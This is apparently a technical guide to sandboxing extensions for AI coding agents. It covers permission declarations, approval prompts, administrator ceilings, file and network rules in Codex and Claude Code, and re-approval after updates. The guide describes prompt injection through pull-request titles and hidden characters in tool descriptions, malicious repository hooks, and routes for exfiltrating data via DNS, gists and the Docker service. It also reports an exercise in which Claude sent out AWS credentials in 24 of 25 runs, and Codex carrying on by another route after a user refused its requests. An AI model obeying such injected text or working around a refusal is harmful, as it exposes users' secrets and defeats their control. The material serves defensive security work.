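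Standing rules might help if repeated prompts are the problem. Ting Yan tested them in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each participant supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group decided whether to approve each action. Another decided only on the actions a model sent them, which included all 7 excessive ones. The last group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

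The group that wrote its own rules blocked the least:

| How permissions worked | Prompts per person | Excessive actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| Model passes some actions on | 10.0 | 54% |
| User sets standing rules | 10.9 | 40% |

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had to make most decisions during the task, and they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw. The "never" rules blocked all 31 of the excessive actions they covered, but participants set only 16 such rules.

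Nothing real was at stake in the experiment, and participants may have welcomed some of the extra actions, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also recruited additional people only for the standing-rules group, so the assignment wasn't fully random. The difference between that group and the model-reviewed group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Still, fatigue can't easily explain the result, since the people who saw the most prompts also refused the most. With only 18 actions, the session was probably too short to wear anyone out.

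The study is a reason not to expect users to write a firm policy for extensions from scratch. A declaration that names one file and one host gives them a specific limit to accept or refuse.

### Asking rarely, and asking every time

The argument for asking users rarely is that each routine prompt makes them less attentive to the next. OpenAI's *Sandbox* documentation for Codex gives this as a reason to have a sandbox. With the usual setting for local work, Codex runs commands inside the sandbox without asking and requests approval only when it needs to go outside it. Some products also let a second model approve or deny requests in the user's place.

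Sources disagree on whether a user's approval of one action that crosses the sandbox boundary should cover later ones. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a choice between approving a single action and approving that type of action for the rest of the session. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* states, "Allow-once / run-many is not an adequate control," and recommends approval for every instance of an action that would otherwise break the isolation rules, such as an unlisted network connection.

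NVIDIA's point is strong because of prompt injection. Suppose a developer sees that a request to push some commits to GitHub is harmless and approves all pushes for the session. An hour later, an instruction in a pull-request title leads the model to push something else. The stored approval covers this push too, although the developer agreed to push quite different contents.

Applied to everything, the same rule would bring fatigue back. NVIDIA's guidance acknowledges the risk of habituation and sorts actions into four tiers to keep prompts rare:

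1. An organisation blocks access to critical files outside the workspace, and no user can approve an exception.
2. The agent reads and writes inside the workspace without asking, except for configuration files.
3. Specific operations that a function needs, such as reading one named SSH key, are on an allowlist.
4. Everything else is off by default, and the user can approve it case by case.

A declaration can supply the entries for the third tier. The changelog extension declares api.github.com, so the user can approve that host once and never be asked about it again. If the extension tries to reach any other host, the agent program should refuse and report the attempt instead of asking the user. The user has little basis for judging an unexplained address in the middle of a task, and an honest extension that needs another host can declare it in its next version.

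Users then need to give fresh approval only for actions that reach other people, or whose effects depend on their contents and are hard to undo. A local commit is fairly easy to reverse, so a developer who runs the changelog extension every day might reasonably approve commits for a session. But pushing those commits to a shared repository should need new approval each time. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether an action can be undone, which would help users tell such cases apart.

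A refusal also needs a clear scope. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had refused several of Codex's requests during debugging. Codex stopped asking and continued another way, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was respecting the refusals. If a user refuses only one command, the agent can still use others that have the same effect. Refusing access to the file or host that the command uses is more reliable, if something outside the model enforces the refusal.

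### Ceilings set by administrators

An administrator can set a ceiling, a limit that no user's approval can exceed. An extension then gets only the access that it declares, the user approves and the ceiling permits.

OpenAI's *Managed configuration* documentation divides Codex's central settings into managed defaults, which users can change during a session, and requirements, which they can't override. If a user's setting conflicts with a requirement, Codex switches to a permitted value and notifies the user. Administrators can use requirements to forbid reading `.env` files, limit which MCP servers Codex will start, or require a prompt before particular commands, such as `git commit` and `git push`. These command rules can require a prompt or forbid a command, but they can't allow a command, so a mistake in them can't give an agent extra access.

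Requirements can also limit which permission profiles a user may select. A profile is a named set of file and network rules. Codex has three built-in profiles: `:read-only`, `:workspace` and `:danger-full-access`, which removes the local restrictions. According to OpenAI's *Permissions* documentation, once an administrator sets `allowed_permission_profiles`, Codex denies every profile not on the list, including built-in profiles and any that OpenAI adds in future versions. For example, an administrator can block full access by allowing only `:read-only` and `:workspace`.

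Codex denies any profile the list omits, which is the right default because nobody can list a profile that doesn't exist yet. If Codex permitted omitted profiles, an update could add a broader one, and every user could select it before the administrator knew about it. However, a useful new profile also stays unavailable until someone adds it to the list.

A list of names controls only which profiles people may choose, so it also matters who can edit a profile's contents. In one documentation example, an organisation's ordinary settings define a profile for one project folder, and a user's settings add a second folder to the same profile. Administrators can also define profiles in the requirements file, which is better for profiles that users should not widen.

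The ceiling can also fail to load. Organisations can distribute requirements through OpenAI's cloud service, but Codex starts without them if it can't reach the service and has no valid saved copy. Codex also reads requirements from a file on the machine, so an organisation that depends on the ceiling should install that file too.

### Trust before loading

Approval does not protect the user if code runs before they can refuse it. Coding agents are prone to this because many read settings from the project folder, and a stranger may have written those settings.

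Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received several vulnerability reports about Claude Code, three of which described ways to exploit this gap. In the simplest case, a developer would copy a repository to review a proposed change, and the repository's settings file, `.claude/settings.json`, would define a hook containing the attacker's command. Claude Code read the project's settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so the command ran without the developer's agreement.

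Anthropic fixed all three faults by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts the trust prompt before it parses or runs any project configuration. Delaying only the hooks would not have been enough, because reading a file can also have effects. For example, a setting might change where the program sends its requests or exploit a bug in the code that reads the file.

A safe start-up follows this order:

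1. Load the administrator's requirements and the user's own settings, both from outside the project.
2. Show the project's location and ask whether the user trusts it.
3. If the user agrees, read the project's configuration and list the extensions, hooks and permissions it asks for.
4. Check those requests against the ceiling and the user's existing grants, and ask about anything new.
5. Start the extensions.

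The fourth step is separate because trusting a folder should not approve everything its files request. NVIDIA warns that project settings can contain lists of allowed commands, so an attacker who can edit those lists can expand what the agent is allowed to do. A project's settings should be able to narrow the user's permissions without approval, but widen them only with specific approval. Claude Code doesn't ask whether to trust a repository in scripted sessions, so whoever writes the script has to decide beforehand.

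### Asking again after an update

A user approves an extension as it is at the time, but it can change later. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for securing MCP tools, uses "rug pull" to mean a provider maliciously changing a tool after the user has consented to it. An ordinary update can also widen a tool's access.

The agent program should tie each grant to the extension's version and to a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from the package's contents that changes if the contents do. When the hash changes, the program compares the new declaration with the old one. If the new version needs the same access or less, the grant carries over and the program records the new hash. If it needs more, the program keeps the old version or suspends the extension until the user decides whether to allow the added access.

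If version 1.1.0 of the changelog extension reads only the `.git` folder and the old changelog instead of the whole workspace, the user needs no prompt. If version 1.2.0 adds hooks.slack.com to post each changelog to a chat channel, the prompt should show only that new line. The new code in either version could still be malicious, but the sandbox would limit it to access the user has approved.

Tool descriptions need the same treatment, since changing a description was enough for the malicious server's attack in the WhatsApp demonstration to work. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) recommends that clients store a hash of the approved description and ask for approval again when a server returns a different description under the same name. The client should compute the hash from the raw text, because instructions can be hidden in characters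 that an approval screen may not display.

Current software rarely does any of this. In September 2026, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee surveyed how eight MCP clients, development kits and scanners respond when an approved tool begins to accept a wider range of inputs (*SchemaCaps*, 2026). None of the six products whose behaviour they could determine asked for approval again, and the documentation for the other two, Claude Desktop and Cursor, described no such check. VS Code, for example, ties its approvals to an identifier based on the tool's name, so they remain valid after the change.

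The researchers also measured how many questions different rules would produce. They collected 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers and compared each release with the next, which gave 565 pairs. For every tool in both releases, they checked the schema, a formal description of the inputs the tool accepts.

| When the client asks again | Questions across 565 updates |
|---|---|
| Any part of the tool's definition changes, including its description | 2,004 |
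| The schema changes | 1,197 |
| The schema may accept something new | 645 |
| Calls that used to work might now fail | 617 |

The last rule produces the fewest questions, but it is a poor guide to security because it checks whether an update breaks anything, and giving a tool more power usually doesn't. Between versions 0.1.34 and 0.1.35, the Desktop Commander server added a choice of shell, the program that interprets a command, to its command-running tool. Old calls still worked, but a user who had approved certain commands for one shell could no longer be sure what they would do in another. Of 580 schema changes that left old calls working, 412 let a tool accept something new. Most of these were probably harmless, but the researchers judged that at least 76 added or widened an input that affects what the tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs.

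Asking only when the schema may accept something new produces about half as many questions as asking after every schema change. But this rule ignores descriptions, and 807 of the 2,004 questions in the first row came from changes to a description or title alone. Adding those would bring the total to at least 1,452. People already skim prompts, and this would add many more, so a client should gather all of an update's changes into one prompt and highlight the altered words.

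The burden would also vary greatly between servers. The 337 updates to official reference servers produced 40 of the 645 questions, while the 228 updates to popular third-party servers produced the other 605. The sample isn't random and includes at most 20 releases of each server, so these figures are only a rough guide to what a typical user would face.

Comparing schemas reliably is difficult. An earlier version of the researchers' rule missed 27 widening changes in a test of 600, though they have since fixed the rule. Comparing declarations should be easier when they list exact paths and hosts, because a program can check whether each new entry was already on the approved list. Wildcards make this check harder, which is another reason to avoid them.

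Neither comparison can detect when a remote server's operator changes its code but leaves every description and schema the same. The user's machine never receives that code, so the agent program cannot hash it. Grants for remote servers should therefore expire sooner than those for local packages, and the accompanying tokens should carry as few rights as the job allows.

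## Isolating the extension's process and restricting its files

An approved grant limits an extension only if something outside the extension blocks all other access. For files, this is usually the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every request to open a file or start a program.

How to isolate an extension depends on its kind. A local MCP server can run under its own limits, while a skill's script runs under whatever limits the agent program places on shell commands. If a skill contains just instructions, only limits on the agent's own tools have any effect.

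### Choosing a boundary

The options differ in how much code has to work correctly for the limit to hold, and in how much work they create for the user or the extension's author.

| Boundary | What enforces the limit | What the user has to trust | Speed and set-up | Extensions it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The machine's own kernel | The kernel and the program that sets the rules | Very little delay; uses software already on the machine | Local servers and scripts that need the user's files and tools |
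| Container | The same kernel, which gives the process a separate set of files | The kernel, the container software and the image | Short start-up; someone has to build an image | Servers with a fixed set of dependencies |
| gVisor | A second kernel that runs as an ordinary program and handles most requests itself | gVisor, plus the host kernel for the requests gVisor makes | Container start-up, with slower file and network operations; Linux only | Unknown code on shared servers |
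| Virtual machine | A hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machine | The hypervisor and the software that shares folders with it | A full boot, more memory and a second system to maintain | Extensions that install software or run many unknown programs |
| WebAssembly component | A runtime that supplies every outside function the component can call | The runtime and those functions | Quick start; the author has to compile the code for WebAssembly | Small tools that don't start other programs |
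| Remote service | The separation between two computers | The provider | Network delay, uploads and usually a bill | Work on data that may leave the machine |

On Linux, a container relies on the same kernel features as a process sandbox, so a serious kernel bug can let code escape from either. They differ mainly in which files are available to the process at the start. A process sandbox usually exposes parts of the user's own system, including installed programs. A container starts from an image, a prepared set of files, and the user adds folders to it.

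gVisor puts another layer between the code and the host kernel. Anthropic uses it on its own servers for code that Claude runs in claude.ai, where the main task is to protect the company's infrastructure and keep customers apart. The files there last only for the session, and the code has no access to the customer's machine. That would be little use to an extension that edits a local repository.

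A virtual machine has its own kernel, so code that takes over this kernel still has to get past the hypervisor. Docker Sandboxes run a whole coding agent in a microVM, a pared-down virtual machine. But maintaining a second environment takes work. In *Docker Sandboxes Kits*, Bisi (2026) describes building his own configuration for Command Code, a coding agent for which Docker has no template. According to Docker's documentation, its sandboxes also don't pick up agent settings from the user's home folder.

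Local MCP servers can be especially awkward to run in a virtual machine. Anthropic took them out of Claude Cowork's virtual machine because they were harder to audit there, broke when the virtual machine was updated, and sometimes needed a database or another program on the host. They now run like any other software the user installs, without the virtual machine's protection.

Another option is to move only the agent's commands into a sandbox. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents tools that make Claude Code, Codex or Pi run every command in a Linux sandbox that can access only chosen folders and hosts. Willison built three prototypes, based on WebAssembly, Apple's container software and the QEMU emulator.

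With a remote sandbox, the user has to upload whatever the extension needs. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, has built-in support for seven remote sandbox providers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026). One of them, E2B, warns that its sandboxes can reach the open internet by default, so hostile code could send out anything the user uploads. The changelog extension only needs to update one text file, which doesn't justify sending a private repository to another company.

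### WebAssembly and Wassette

WebAssembly is a compact program format first developed for running code in web browsers. A WebAssembly component can't make system calls, which ordinary programs use to request files and connections from the kernel. It can call only the functions that its runtime supplies. If the runtime gives it a handle to one folder, the component can open files there, but it can't open files in another folder just by knowing the path. The handle is therefore close to a capability in the strict sense.

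Microsoft's Wassette, an MCP server, uses this approach for agent tools. It downloads components from a registry, runs them on the Wasmtime runtime and presents their functions to the agent as tools. Microsoft's *What is Wassette?* lists permissions for files, the network and system resources. A new component has none of these permissions until someone grants them, which matters because Microsoft's *Introducing Wassette* (2025) describes agents fetching components on their own.

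The changelog extension would suit this design fairly well, since it reads history with a library and doesn't need to start git. Its author would have to compile that library and the extension's other dependencies for WebAssembly, which can be difficult for code that expects a normal operating system. An existing Python or Node.js server would have to be rebuilt as a component to run in Wassette.

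Wassette is an early project, and its README, reproduced in the directory entry *wassette*, warns that it isn't ready for production and may change significantly. GitPedia's *Wassette*, a copy of the project page updated in June 2026, lists version 0.4.0 of 4 February 2026 as the latest release. Developers can reasonably use it for experiments, but a company shouldn't make it the only barrier between untrusted tools and sensitive files.

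### How much code to trust

Adding checks around an extension also adds code that can fail. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes a tool from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that combines the macOS process sandbox with four checkpoints for shell commands, Python code, MCP servers and network traffic. The checkpoints share a history of the agent's actions, so they can enforce rules that a process sandbox alone normally can't express, such as blocking web requests after the agent has read a customer-data folder.

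AWS's Marc Brooker acknowledges that Strands Box has more code to trust than simpler sandboxes, including complex interpreters, and that a bug could let an action bypass the policy. Anthropic's experience suggests this concern is real. Hypervisors, gVisor, and seccomp (a Linux filter for system calls) have been dependable in its products, while a proxy it wrote itself failed.

It is therefore better to rely on the kernel for a simple limit, such as permission to write one file. Strands Box lets users grant files directly, and the operating system then enforces the limit without consulting the policy engine. However, reading one of these files leaves no entry in the shared history, so the read won't affect any rule that depends on that history.

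### Why Codex uses the existing environment

Codex runs commands in a process sandbox rather than a virtual machine or container. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that developers often customise their laptops heavily, that reproducing that setup in a Docker container can take work, and that some workflows depend on tools on the host. For example, a test may need a particular compiler or a local database.

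To keep these workflows going, Codex's built-in `:workspace` profile lets commands read most of what the user can read. It limits writes to the workspace and temporary folders, keeps the `.git` and `.codex` folders read-only, and turns off network access. OpenAI acknowledges that commands may therefore be able to read API keys stored elsewhere on the machine. A command can also write a file that causes harm later if another program runs it outside the sandbox.

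These defaults suit a coding agent, whose next command nobody can predict, but an extension with a good declaration needs much narrower access. The changelog extension doesn't need the developer's compilers, so most of the argument for broad read access doesn't apply to it.

Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, explains that OpenAI rejected AppContainer, Windows' built-in application sandbox, because it suits programs whose needs are known in advance, while Codex may have to run shells, package managers and any other tool the task requires. An extension that declares which files and hosts it needs is much closer to the programs AppContainer was designed for.

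### How a restricted process starts on Linux

On Linux, Codex uses bubblewrap, a small program that builds a restricted view of the system, together with seccomp. If the changelog server runs this way, it starts in roughly these steps:

1. Codex converts the file permissions into instructions for bubblewrap and starts it.
2. bubblewrap creates namespaces, which give a process its own version of something the whole system normally shares. A user namespace lets an ordinary account rearrange its view of the files without administrator rights. A mount namespace holds that view, and a network namespace can cut the process off from outside connections.
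3. bubblewrap builds a new file tree from the permitted files and folders. It makes the repository read-only, makes CHANGELOG.md writable and covers forbidden files with empty ones. If bubblewrap leaves out a folder, the process can't see it.
4. bubblewrap sets a flag that prevents the process from gaining extra rights by running a program such as `sudo`.
5. The launcher installs a seccomp filter, which can block system calls such as those that open network connections. The filter can't choose between files, because it sees the memory address of a path but not the text stored there.
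6. The launcher replaces itself with the changelog server, which is under all these limits from its first instruction.

OpenAI's *Sandbox* documentation notes that Ubuntu 24.04 may block the user namespace even after the user installs bubblewrap. Loading an additional security profile for bubblewrap fixes this. Turning off Ubuntu's restriction for the whole machine also works, but it weakens a protection unrelated to the extension, so OpenAI recommends loading the profile first.

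Landlock, another Linux feature, lets a process give up file access without using namespaces. The process lists the folders it still needs to access, and the kernel blocks access to the rest. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes an earlier version of the Codex sandbox that used Landlock for its file rules. Codex now keeps Landlock as a fallback for systems where its usual method doesn't work.

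A Landlock rule that allows reading a folder also allows reading everything inside it, and no later rule can exclude one file. To let the changelog extension read the repository but not `.env`, the launcher would have to grant access to the other files and folders one by one.

### How it starts on macOS and Windows

macOS has a built-in sandbox called Seatbelt. Codex writes a profile containing the file and network rules and passes it to the `sandbox-exec` command, which applies the profile to itself and then starts the requested program. The process sees the ordinary file tree, but the kernel checks each operation against the profile and returns an error if the profile doesn't allow it. Seatbelt comes with every Mac and needs no set-up. However, as Willison (2025) noted when Codex CLI was new, Apple provides very little documentation for `sandbox-exec`.

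Windows has no single built-in feature that suits Codex, so OpenAI combined several. A set-up program runs once with administrator rights:

1. It creates a security identifier, a label to which Windows can attach permissions, for the sandbox alone.
2. It creates two local user accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`, and encrypts their passwords.
3. It adds firewall rules that block all outgoing traffic from the offline account.
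4. It gives both accounts read access to common folders, including the real user's profile, which other accounts normally can't read.

For each command, Codex starts a small helper program under one of the two accounts. The helper creates a restricted token, a Windows object that records a process's identity and rights, and uses it to launch the command. The command can then write to a file only if both the sandbox account and at least one identifier on the token's short list have permission to write there. That list includes the sandbox's own identifier.

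OpenAI first tried a version that didn't need administrator rights. It could limit writes, but it controlled the network mainly through environment variables that directed programs to a dead address. Many tools would obey these settings, but a program could ignore them and open its own connection. Windows couldn't apply a firewall rule to the restricted token alone, so OpenAI had to create a separate user account for the firewall to block.

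### Why child processes stay restricted

An extension could easily escape its limits if they applied only to its first process. For example, a server that couldn't read an SSH key could start a shell to read it.

The kernel prevents this by storing the limits with the process and passing them to every child. On Linux, a child inherits the parent's namespaces, seccomp filters and Landlock rules. It can add restrictions but can't remove a filter or rule it inherited. On macOS, the Seatbelt profile passes to the child, and on Windows, the child normally runs with a copy of the parent's token. The same limits therefore apply to the extension's libraries, its scripts and any program they start.

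Programs that were already running don't inherit the sandbox's restrictions. Docker, for example, has a background service that starts containers. If a sandboxed extension can connect to that service, the extension can request a container with access to the whole disk. The service would create the container outside the sandbox, using the service's own much broader rights. OpenAI's *Permissions* documentation calls access to such local connections an "escape hatch" and recommends using it sparingly.

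### Running an MCP server inside the Codex sandbox

Codex's permission profiles restrict the commands that the agent runs, which normally include a skill's scripts. They don't apply to MCP servers, which the documentation lists among the parts of Codex that have their own controls. A developer could therefore choose `:read-only` and still have a local MCP server that can write anywhere the developer can.

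The developer can close this gap with `codex sandbox`, an experimental command that runs any program inside the Codex sandbox. Codex normally starts the changelog server by running `changelog-server`. The developer can instead tell Codex to start the sandbox command, which then starts the server:

```toml
[mcp_servers.changelog]
command = "codex"
args = [
  "sandbox",
  "--permissions-profile", "changelog",
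  "-C", "/home/dev/code/shop",
  "--",
  "changelog-server"
]
```

The profile named `changelog` contains the server's limits. The `-C` option sets the working folder, and everything after the double dash is the command to run. The server can still exchange messages with Codex because it inherits standard input and output streams that are already open. The folder is fixed, so a developer with several projects needs an entry for each one or a small script that fills in the right path.

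A company that sets central limits should add `--include-managed-config` to the sandbox command. According to OpenAI's *Command line options*, the command leaves out managed requirements by default when it loads a named profile. Without this option, the server could get access that the administrator has forbidden for ordinary Codex commands.

It helps to test the profile on something harmless first. *Codex CLI Security Testing Tools* (Vaughan, 2026) gives several examples of running a single command under the sandbox. A developer could run `cat .env` under the changelog profile and check that it fails. On macOS, the `--log-denials` option lists what the sandbox blocked, which is useful when a legitimate extension stops working.

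### The changelog extension's file rules

The extension should be able to read the repository and write CHANGELOG.md, but not read `.env` files. In Codex's format, the profile could look like this:

```toml
[permissions.changelog.filesystem]
":minimal" = "read"
glob_scan_max_depth = 3

[permissions.changelog.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"." = "read"
"docs" = "read"
"CHANGELOG.md" = "write"
"**/*.env" = "deny"
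```

`:minimal` covers the system files that common tools need to run. The entries under `:workspace_roots` apply inside the project folder, where `.` means the folder itself. The `docs` line has no effect now, but it would keep the documentation read-only if someone later made the whole project writable. The profile covers only files. Network access is off by default, so the extension needs a network rule before it can fetch pull-request titles.

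Extending one of OpenAI's built-in profiles would be a mistake here, because `:workspace` would let the extension write throughout the project and in the temporary folders. OpenAI does generally recommend extending a built-in profile so that its protections carry over.

When several entries cover a path, Codex uses the most specific one. If two entries name exactly the same path, `deny` beats `write`, and `write` beats `read`. A tie can occur when one entry gives a path relative to the project and another gives it in full. Suppose the developer adds two full paths to the `filesystem` table:

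```toml
"~/code/shop/docs" = "deny"
"~/code/shop/CHANGELOG.md" = "read"
```

The rules then produce these results for five paths:

| Path | Entries that cover it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `~/code/shop/src/app.js` | `.` allows reading | Read only |
| `~/code/shop/CHANGELOG.md` | `.` allows reading; one exact entry allows writing, another only reading | Read and write, because `write` wins the tie |
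| `~/code/shop/docs/roadmap.md` | `.` allows reading; one entry for `docs` allows reading, another denies access | No access, because `deny` wins the tie |
| `~/code/shop/.env` | `.` allows reading; `**/*.env` denies access | No access, because the pattern is more specific |
| `~/.ssh/id_ed25519` | None | No access |

The developer may have added the `read` entry with the full path of CHANGELOG.md to stop the extension from changing the file, but a `read` entry doesn't do that. To make the file read-only, the developer has to change or remove the `write` entry. A `deny` entry would stop the extension from reading the file as well as writing to it.

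On Linux, bubblewrap can only mount a file that already exists, so the developer may need to create an empty CHANGELOG.md before starting the extension.

A symbolic link is a file that redirects to another path. A stranger's repository could contain a CHANGELOG.md that links to the developer's shell start-up file, outside the project. If the launcher checked only the link's name, it might let the extension write to that file. Anthropic advises resolving links before checking whether a path is allowed.

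### What the `.env` pattern misses

The pattern `**/*.env` should match files ending in `.env` at any depth, but bubblewrap can't apply patterns. On Linux and Windows, Codex may therefore need to search the project before the sandbox starts and block each matching file it finds. The `glob_scan_max_depth` setting limits how deep it searches.

OpenAI's documentation gives three separate patterns as an alternative to this search, which show what each level covers:

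| Depth | Equivalent pattern | A file it finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `*.env` | `local.env` |
| 2 | `*/*.env` | `config/local.env` |
| 3 | `*/*/*.env` | `api/config/local.env` |
| 4 | `*/*/*/*.env` | `services/api/config/local.env` |

With the limit set to 3, Codex doesn't find `services/api/config/local.env`, so the file isn't blocked. The extension can read it because the broader rule that makes the project readable still applies. Raising the limit to 4 would fix the problem for this file, but it would make the start-up search longer, and another project might keep its secrets one folder deeper.

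On macOS, Seatbelt can apply a pattern when a process opens a file, so Codex doesn't need to search for matching files first. The same profile could therefore protect a matching file on a Mac but leave it readable on a Linux machine.

The search also happens only once, before the process starts. That matters little for a command that finishes in seconds, but an MCP server may run all day. If the developer creates a new `.env` file in the afternoon, a search from that morning won't have found it, and the server can read the file until the next restart.

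The pattern may also miss other copies of a secret. It doesn't match names such as `.env.local` or `.env.production`, which many projects use. If somebody committed a `.env` file and later deleted it, its contents are still in the repository's history, which the extension has to read.

Listing what the extension may read is safer than listing every possible secret. For this project, the developer could allow the `.git` folder, CHANGELOG.md and the file that contains the version number. The extension would then have no access to `services`, however deeply the secrets there were nested. This takes more work than allowing the whole repository, and it wouldn't hide secrets in the Git history, but it doesn't depend on a search finding every sensitive file.

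### When the system can't enforce a rule

Some systems can't enforce every profile. The launcher then has to refuse to start the program or run it with weaker limits.

On macOS, Codex won't run a command if Seatbelt can't enforce the selected policy. On Linux and Windows, it may switch to a fallback method, but it refuses policies whose mix of read, write and deny rules the fallback can't support. The Windows fallback has weaker network isolation than the main sandbox.

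GitLab made the opposite choice for its Duo Agent Platform, which can run agents on build servers. The platform uses Anthropic's open-source sandbox software. If that software is missing or lacks the rights to create the necessary namespaces, the job by default runs without a sandbox and logs a warning. The job may still finish normally, so a team might not notice for months that its sandbox rules have no effect.

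Since version 19.6, GitLab administrators have been able to make such jobs fail instead. Individual projects can't override this setting, but it isn't a complete guarantee. GitLab checks for a program named `srt`, and if a project supplies its own container image, whoever controls that image could include an `srt` that does nothing.

Running without the sandbox lets work continue, and it may be acceptable when a company runs its own code on a disposable server with no valuable credentials. It's a poor default for an extension from a stranger, because the user approved the extension on the understanding that it couldn't access certain files.

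Refusal can also tempt users to turn the sandbox off, so the agent program should name the rule it can't enforce and offer a stricter one it can enforce. On a Linux machine that has only Landlock, for example, the program can't allow the whole repository except for the `.env` files. But it can allow the `.git` folder, the version file and CHANGELOG.md, which is all the changelog extension needs.

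## Restricting network destinations and credentials

File rules limit what an extension can read, but the changelog extension has to read the repository to do its job. Keeping the developer's source code private therefore depends mostly on the network rules, which limit where the extension can send what it has read.

In February 2026, an internal exercise at Anthropic showed that the model itself may offer little protection. A researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prepared prompt. Among routine set-up steps, the prompt asked Claude to read the AWS credentials file, encode its contents and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Filters that detect departures from the user's wishes could not help, because the request came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections are effective in such a case.

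### Starting with no network

The simplest restriction is to block all network access, as Codex does by default for commands. An extension that declares no hosts should also run without network access. A Linux network namespace or a Windows firewall rule can enforce this for every protocol, so a program can't bypass the block by using something other than HTTP or HTTPS.

This setting also needs testing. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug in the open-source software behind Claude Code's sandbox. The strictest policy, which listed no permitted domains, could leave the network open. Version 0.0.16 fixed the bug, which users could have found by trying to fetch a web page from inside the sandbox.

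Like file limits, network limits in current agent programs often don't cover extensions. Anthropic explains that Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not hooks or local MCP servers. The sandbox's list of allowed domains doesn't restrict the built-in tool for fetching web pages either. GitHub's firewall for its Copilot cloud agent covers only processes that the agent starts through its shell tool, not MCP servers.

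The changelog server therefore needs its own wrapper, such as `codex sandbox` in Codex. For Claude Code, Anthropic recommends running the whole agent program in a container, a virtual machine or its sandbox software.

### Two ways to open one destination

The changelog extension needs to reach api.github.com. Computers connect to numerical addresses, and the domain name system (DNS) translates names into those addresses. A launcher can enforce the permission by checking either the name or the address.

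The first method filters traffic by IP address. Before the extension starts, the launcher looks up the addresses of api.github.com, adds them to the firewall's list of permitted destinations and blocks everything else. AgentBox, the container Bühler and colleagues built to enforce declarations, works this way. The kernel applies the rules to every program and every protocol, and the extension needs no changes.

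But a service can change its addresses while an MCP server is running. The firewall then blocks the permitted service and may allow whoever receives the old address next. The firewall also can't distinguish between websites that share an address, as many do because they use the same hosting or content delivery company. Formal's *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem*, a security vendor's blog post, discusses the firewall in Anthropic's ready-made development container for Claude Code. That firewall permits connections to GitHub's servers generally, so code inside the container can still post a stolen credential as a gist, a text snippet that GitHub hosts.

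DNS can also carry data out. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Development containers* lists DNS and SSH among the outgoing connections that this firewall permits. If a program looks up a name such as `stolen-text.attacker.example`, the query containing the stolen text eventually reaches the attacker's name server.

The second method uses an egress proxy, a program through which all outgoing traffic must pass:

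1. The launcher gives the extension a network whose only exit leads to the proxy.
2. The extension asks the proxy for a connection to api.github.com on port 443.
3. The proxy compares the name with the allowlist, looks up its current address and connects.
4. The extension and GitHub set up encryption over this connection, and the proxy passes the encrypted data back and forth.

The proxy looks up the hostname again for each connection, so it still works when addresses change. It can also distinguish two hostnames that share an address, and the extension doesn't need DNS access.

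A proxy can reliably restrict a program's network destinations only if the program has no other route to the network. Programs usually find a proxy through environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, which they can ignore. Wiesen describes this weakness in OpenAI's first Windows sandbox. On Linux, OpenAI puts the process in a separate network namespace with a small bridge that leads only to the proxy, so a program that ignores the variables can't connect at all.

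That failure is safe, but it can be confusing. In *Codex internet access not working*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user's tests couldn't reach the service they needed. Another user replied that requests made with Node.js's `fetch` have to use the proxy variable. The right fix is to configure the program to use the proxy, not to open a direct connection.

The two methods work best together. The firewall or namespace blocks every route except the one to the proxy, which filters traffic by domain name. Programs that don't use web protocols may still need extra support. Codex also offers a SOCKS5 proxy, which can carry other kinds of traffic, while Docker blocks raw TCP and UDP connections from its sandboxes.

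### Writing the rule in Codex

The file profile for the changelog extension left the network off. The developer can open one host by adding two tables:

```toml
[permissions.changelog.network]
enabled = true

[permissions.changelog.network.domains]
"api.github.com" = "allow"
```

In a Codex domain rule, one asterisk or two can change the meaning considerably:

| Rules | `api.github.com` | `github.com` | `gist.github.com` |
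|---|---|---|---|
| Allow `api.github.com` | Yes | No | No |
| Allow `*.github.com` | Yes | No | Yes |
| Allow `**.github.com` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Allow `*` | Yes | Yes | Yes, like every other public host |
| Allow `*.github.com`, deny `gist.github.com` | Yes | No | No |
| Allow `api.github.com`, deny `*.github.com` | No | No | No |

As the last row shows, a `deny` entry for a domain overrides any `allow` entry, however specific. Codex's file rules differ, because a specific entry can reopen one folder inside a forbidden area. The domain rule makes a central block hard to undo by accident, but an administrator who denies `*.github.com` also disables the changelog extension.

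The declaration specified port 443 only, but Codex's format can't express that restriction. According to OpenAI's *Permissions* documentation, Codex removes simple port numbers from domain rules, so the approved permission is slightly wider than the declared one.

The same documentation notes that `enabled = true` doesn't start the proxy by itself. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that under Codex's older settings, network access without the proxy is unrestricted. The developer should therefore check from inside the sandbox that a request to api.github.com succeeds and one to another host fails.

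Another part of the agent program can also allow hosts that aren't on the list, through a hook described in OpenAI's *codex-network-proxy*, the proxy's technical guide. For example, if a user has approved all `curl` commands for a session, the hook can let those commands connect to unlisted hosts. It can't override a `deny` rule, so an organisation that wants to rule out a particular host should deny it explicitly, even though unlisted hosts are normally blocked.

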